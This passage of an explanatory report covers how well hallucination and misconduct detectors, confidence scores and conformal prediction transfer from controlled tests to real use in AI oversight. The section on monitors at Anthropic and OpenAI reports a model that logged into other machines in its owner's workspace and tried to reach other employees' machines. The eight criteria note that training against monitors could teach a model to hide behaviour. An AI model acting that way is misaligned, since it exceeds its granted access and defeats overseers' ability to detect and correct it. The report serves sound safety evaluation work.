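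| | All questions | Answers under 15 characters | Answers over 60 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Semantic entropy therefore kept a clear lead on a specialist subject, although the figures for very short answers are uncertain (the 95% interval for 0.88 is 0.74 to 1.00). Its AUROC also depended on the sampling settings and fell to 0.71 when the researchers made GPT-4o's replies less random.

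Three specialists checked the answers to 105 questions, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their marks. But they also found that the grouping by meaning had fully worked for only 30% of the questions. In the main analysis, the researchers counted an answer as wrong whenever two groups tied for the largest. Widely scattered replies have high entropy and produce more ties, so this rule alone can raise the AUROC. If the researchers also applied it to the specialists' marks, it could explain part of the 0.97.

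These were still exam questions with one reference answer each. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested harder clinical problems and found that confidence based on agreement among samples stayed too high while accuracy was low, which is consistent with confident hallucinations.

Choosing the most accurate model doesn't guarantee good confidence reports either. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy on medical questions but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.

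### Agents that act over many steps

An agent searches, runs tools and reacts to what it finds, so a useful warning should come before it finishes. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five models state their confidence at every step of research tasks that can take up to 80 searches and page visits. The questions came from two web research sets and Humanity's Last Exam.

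At the final step, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no score had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five scores did not help.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance of confidence estimates midway through a run to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained such a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. One agent, looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, lowered its confidence from 70% to 55% over four unproductive searches, then found the right man and finished at 95%. Its early estimates were based on searches it later dropped. Even a perfect estimator might do poorly halfway through, because the outcome may still depend on what the agent finds next. The researchers recommend letting the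 agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway.

Well-calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to give well-calibrated confidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and reports 90% confidence in each. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, all ten will be right 90% of the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that step errors were linked in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the runs.

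Simple scores can also rank failed runs above successful ones on agent tasks. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks, while stated confidence was near chance at 0.485 and 0.523. Length may again be the reason. If successful runs are longer because the agent completes more of the task, their total probability is lower. This would be the opposite of the pattern that helped sequence probability in the realistic instruction-following test.

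## When controlled validation justifies use in oversight

Oversight means checking an AI system's outputs or conduct to catch errors and harmful behaviour. AI companies now use automatic monitors for part of this work, and some are probes like those researchers trained on short true and false sentences. They mostly look for misconduct, such as an agent getting around a restriction, rather than for false statements. But their developers also have to decide whether a score that worked on labelled examples will work on unlabelled text.

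### Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work with nearer-term results. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team wants to read activations because newer models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

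OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that combines activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

In a separate account of models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, a model that noticed a missing resource logged into other machines in its owner's workspace and tried, without success, to log into those of other employees. Replays have the advantage of using the kind of data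 the monitor will run on. But they can include only incidents that somebody has already noticed, so they can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds that nobody has found. Audits of ordinary traffic can fill some of that gap.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards from training to release, introduces safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". It calls them an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A monitor's error rates could be part of a safety case, but only if they hold for the text the monitor will read.

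### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong outputs and falsely flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when half are wrong, as in many controlled tasks, and when 2% are wrong.

| | Half wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 400 of 500 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 14% |

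If π is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs caught and f the share of correct outputs flagged, then

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The detector has the same AUROC in both columns, so a test on balanced data would not reveal that only 14% of its flags are right when 2% of outputs are wrong. For half of the flags to be right at that error rate, the detector could flag no more than 1.6% of the correct outputs while still catching 80% of the wrong ones. Serious misconduct by agents may be much rarer than that. If it occurs in one action out of 10,000, a detector that catches 80% of cases with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still produce about 12.5 false alarms for each real case it catches.

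Layers of monitoring can help with this. If a second detector with the same error rates rechecks everything the first one flags, and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 64% of errors and flags 1% of correct outputs. If 2% of all outputs are wrong, 57% of the outputs flagged by both detectors are actual errors. The gain is smaller if the detectors make mistakes on the same outputs, so a developer has to measure the layers together.

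Flags that are right 14% of the time may still be good enough for a human reviewer. A reviewer who reads the 114 flagged outputs will find 16 errors, compared with about two in 114 outputs picked at random. Blocking the flagged outputs automatically, however, would withhold 98 correct outputs to stop 16 wrong ones, which makes sense only if letting an error through does at least six times as much harm as withholding a correct output.

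### Reweighting needs overlap

Developers could try to correct for the difference between controlled and real text by giving more weight to the controlled examples that are common in real use. If a kind of text x makes up a share p(x) of the controlled data and q(x) of the real data, each example of that kind gets the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The following invented case has two kinds of question. The shares refer to wrong answers only, because the aim is to estimate how many of those a detector misses.

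| Kind of question | Controlled share | Real share | Weight | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for one fact | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 10% |
| Compares two facts | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 40% |

The detector misses 16% of the errors in the controlled data, but the reweighted estimate for real use is 31%. This estimate is correct if the detector misses the same share of each kind of error in both settings. It is less precise than the 16% figure because a few examples have large weights. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 390 here for 1,000 controlled errors.

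Now suppose that half of the real errors occur in open-ended advice, which the controlled data does not contain, and that the other half are divided as before. p(x) is zero for advice, so the weight is undefined. The detector's real miss rate could be anything from 15.5%, if it catches every error in the advice, to 65.5%, if it catches none. More controlled data would not narrow this range.

For controlled validation to justify use in oversight, every kind of text in real use must also occur in the controlled data. Statisticians call this condition overlap. Toy tasks usually don't meet it because their designers get exact answers by leaving out vague wording and questions with no single answer, which are common in open-ended language.

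Even where some overlap exists, estimating the weights is hard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call it infeasible for raw text because there are too many possible prompts. They instead convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart, and calculate the weights from its output. Such a classifier can also check for overlap with little computation. If it can nearly always tell a controlled prompt from a real one, the controlled prompts get little weight and can't substitute for the real ones. The classifier may be relying on a harmless difference, such as formatting, so a developer should remove obvious differences like this first.

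### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time, however poor the probabilities are.

For nine multiple-choice questions with known answers, each question's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the largest of the nine scores is 0.65, the set for a tenth question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.35. This set misses the right answer only if the tenth question's score is larger than the other nine. If the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the tenth is no more likely than any other to have the largest score, so this happens at most one time in ten. With n questions with known answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score,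 where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee covers the average over all questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a method can meet a 90% guarantee with sets that contain the right answer for all the easy questions but only 80% of the hard ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets, so a model with uninformative probabilities may produce sets that include almost every option.

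Exchangeability clearly fails between toy tasks and open-ended text, because inputs such as matrix puzzles and customer complaints are easy to tell apart. Recent tests show that much smaller changes can break the guarantee. Lin and colleagues set cut-offs on one exam subject and applied them to another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and for 16 models. Every model had pairs on which coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, was well below the 90% target. For several models, coverage fell short of the target on more than half of the pairs.

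Their reweighted version raised the median coverage of every model, and the sets grew only modestly. But it guarantees only the target coverage minus a term that depends on how much the scores differ between the subjects, which nobody can calculate without labels from the new subject. With the recommended setting, the method becomes more cautious when a few calibration questions have most of the weight, but not when all of them are equally unlike the new questions. In that case the weights are equal and cancel out, so the cut-off is the same as without reweighting, although Lin and colleagues expect the method to become more cautious then too.

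The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran eight small models. They varied the temperature, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top option, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The table gives the average coverage at one low-temperature setting, using cut-offs from that setting and from the eleven others. The target coverage was 0.90.

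| Benchmark | Cut-off from the same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

Changing the temperature can reduce coverage by pushing an option below the cut-off. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a cut-off of 0.35 admits both. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31, so the second option drops out, although the model still ranks the two in the same order. In this study, coverage was most sensitive at low temperatures, and on a fourth benchmark the average loss was only a few points. A developer who knows the setting in advance can calculate a new cut-off at that setting, which restored coverage in the study.

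Reweighting can't fix this kind of failure because the prompts have not changed, so every weight is 1. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about models whose answers shift under social pressure while the questions stay the same.

Conformal factuality splits a longer answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cut-off. It is meant to ensure that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested it on biographies, mathematics and search questions. When the claims used to set the cut-off came from GPT-4 instead of the model under test, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and a language model labelled the others, so the difference in labelling may explain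 part of the drop.

Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target. But the new cut-off was so strict that it left many answers empty, and an empty answer counts as fully true.

Some shifts do less damage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection when only the mix of subgroups changed. The standard method still caught roughly the intended share of hallucinations, though its results varied more than those of a method designed for such changes.

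### How many real errors a test needs

If a detector misses a share m of all errors, the chance that it catches every one of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 errors, that chance is 0.049. A developer who sees no misses in 300 real errors can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n errors with no misses, the upper limit is about 3/n. A single miss among the 300 errors raises the limit to about 1.6%.

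If 2% of outputs are wrong, people have to check about 15,000 of them to find 300 errors. They can't read only the flagged outputs, because the errors the estimator misses are among the rest. Less ambitious claims require fewer errors. Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 errors, and measuring it to within five takes about 250.

The errors also have to be independent. Mistakes tend to cluster within an answer, so 300 wrong details from 30 biographies give much less assurance than one wrong detail from each of 300 biographies.

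Labeling mistakes can invalidate the test. Suppose 300 of 15,000 outputs are wrong and the judge mislabels 2% of all outputs at random. The judge then marks 294 of the real errors as wrong, along with 294 correct outputs. A detector that truly catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs will flag only 265 of these 588, so its measured catch rate will be 45%. When errors are rare, a second person should therefore check every output the judge marks as wrong.

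For the worst kinds of misconduct, 300 real cases may not exist, and nobody should wait for them to accumulate. Simulated attacks are then the best evidence available. But 300 successes against simulated attacks bound the miss rate only for similar attacks, much as near-perfect results on planted errors gave no assurance about real summaries.

### Eight criteria

The following criteria are a proposal based on the cases in the earlier sections, not an established standard.

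1. The controlled task contains the same sources of uncertainty as the real text. For Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy lost two-thirds of its value when questions had several right answers (see "Semantic entropy on questions with several right answers").
2. The test scores the same unit that people will act on, whether that is a claim, a line or a whole answer. On generated puzzles, scores that ranked well across answers were often near chance within one (see "Whether the best method on generated puzzles stays the best").
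3. The detector beats simple shortcuts such as answer length and type of task. A rule that used only the type of task nearly matched a leading detector on RAGTruth (see "Detectors that check text against a source document").
4. The result holds on whole datasets that played no part in fitting the detector. New questions from a familiar dataset are not enough, as the truth probes that did worse on other benchmarks demonstrate.
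5. The developer sets the cut-off and measures the error rates on labelled text from the intended use. Cut-offs from mathematics worked badly on trivia for several methods (see "Thresholds and prompts under realistic conditions").
6. The developer knows how often the labels are wrong and whether the mistakes depend on something the detector also uses. Judges that penalised long answers made length-based scores look excellent.
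7. Other checks limit the cost of a miss. Even the best probe for invented names and dates missed 28% of them at a false alarm rate of 10%.
8. The developer repeats the validation whenever the model changes or its training makes use of the detector. Several detectors did worse on newer summarisers than on old ones. Training a model to avoid flags could also teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it, a danger that OpenAI discusses for its own monitors.

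A careful controlled task can largely meet the criteria about sources of uncertainty, units and shortcuts, but it can't supply a cut-off for real text or a miss rate on real errors. Those require labelled real text, which is expensive. Controlled tasks are still useful because they let a developer reject weak candidates before paying for labels. They can also show why a method fails, which an average over natural text seldom does.

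### How much evidence each use needs

The consequences of a mistake differ from one use to another, so the evidence should too.

| Use | What controlled results alone can justify | What else the use needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding a method | Often enough, if real text makes the same demand | A check that the format or the marking did not cause the failure |
| Choosing between methods | A shortlist | A comparison on labelled real text, with the model that people will use |
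| Ordering outputs for human review | A trial | Evidence that it beats random order and simple shortcuts on real text |
| Blocking outputs automatically | Nothing | All eight criteria, with enough real errors to limit the miss rate |

Choosing between methods requires testing them on real text because their rankings change easily, as they did between obvious and realistic errors in following instructions. The methods' scores don't need to be well calibrated for this comparison, but there must be enough labelled outputs to tell the methods apart.

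An uninformative score does little harm when it is used only to order outputs for review, because reviewers still find about as many errors as they would by reading at random. Some scores ranked answers backwards on new data, however, and reviewers using them would read the safest outputs first. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample from the bottom of the list, which would expose a reversed ranking and, over time, supply the labelled text needed to estimate the miss rate.

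Blocking is the most demanding use because no person sees the output before the decision takes effect. On the published evidence, none of the detectors in the earlier cases meets all eight criteria. A company may still reasonably block on a score that does not meet them all if the harm is severe and the alternative is no check. It should, however, treat the miss rate as unknown.

### Is failure on a toy task enough to discard a method?

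Chen, Da and colleagues would not use a method on open-ended language if it failed their unit tests on code and sums. How much a failure should count depends on how often methods that work on real text fail the test. Suppose 30% of candidate methods work on real text, and 60% of those that don't work fail the test. If 5% of the working methods fail it, a method that has failed has about a 3% chance of working on real text. If 40% of them fail it, the chance is 22%, which may be too high to ignore. Nobody has measured these rates for any of the tasks described here.

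With the first set of numbers, a method that passes has a 50% chance of working, up from 30%. Failure on a well-chosen task can therefore nearly rule a method out, but a method that passes may still not work, which supports using controlled tasks mainly as a filter.

Some failures do justify rejecting a method. The early-layer truth probes ranked negated sentences backwards, and negation is common in ordinary text, so there is no reason to use those probes. But probes from later layers of the same model passed, so the failure rules out only the early-layer version.

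Other failures occur because the controlled tasks test skills that real use doesn't require. The decision model Jev made errors on small tasks with exact probabilities, which rewarded arithmetic, but it was the best-calibrated model on the public datasets. A developer who had rejected Jev for those errors would have made the wrong choice for the public datasets.

Sequence probability is a less convincing counterexample, because its better rank on realistic instruction-following came from the length of the wrong responses. Its failure on the controlled task correctly indicated that it detected little besides length.

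In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda favours testable proxy tasks that address safety problems in today's models. By that standard, a failure on a toy task should count heavily when the task represents a known problem in real use, and much less when researchers chose the task because its answers were easy to compute.

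If a method fails for an unclear reason, it is worth testing once more before a developer drops it. Changing the answer format or the marking rule takes little work, and a sample of about 60 real errors is enough to identify a method that catches most of them. If the method fails again, the developer would need a specific reason to expect better results elsewhere before keeping it.
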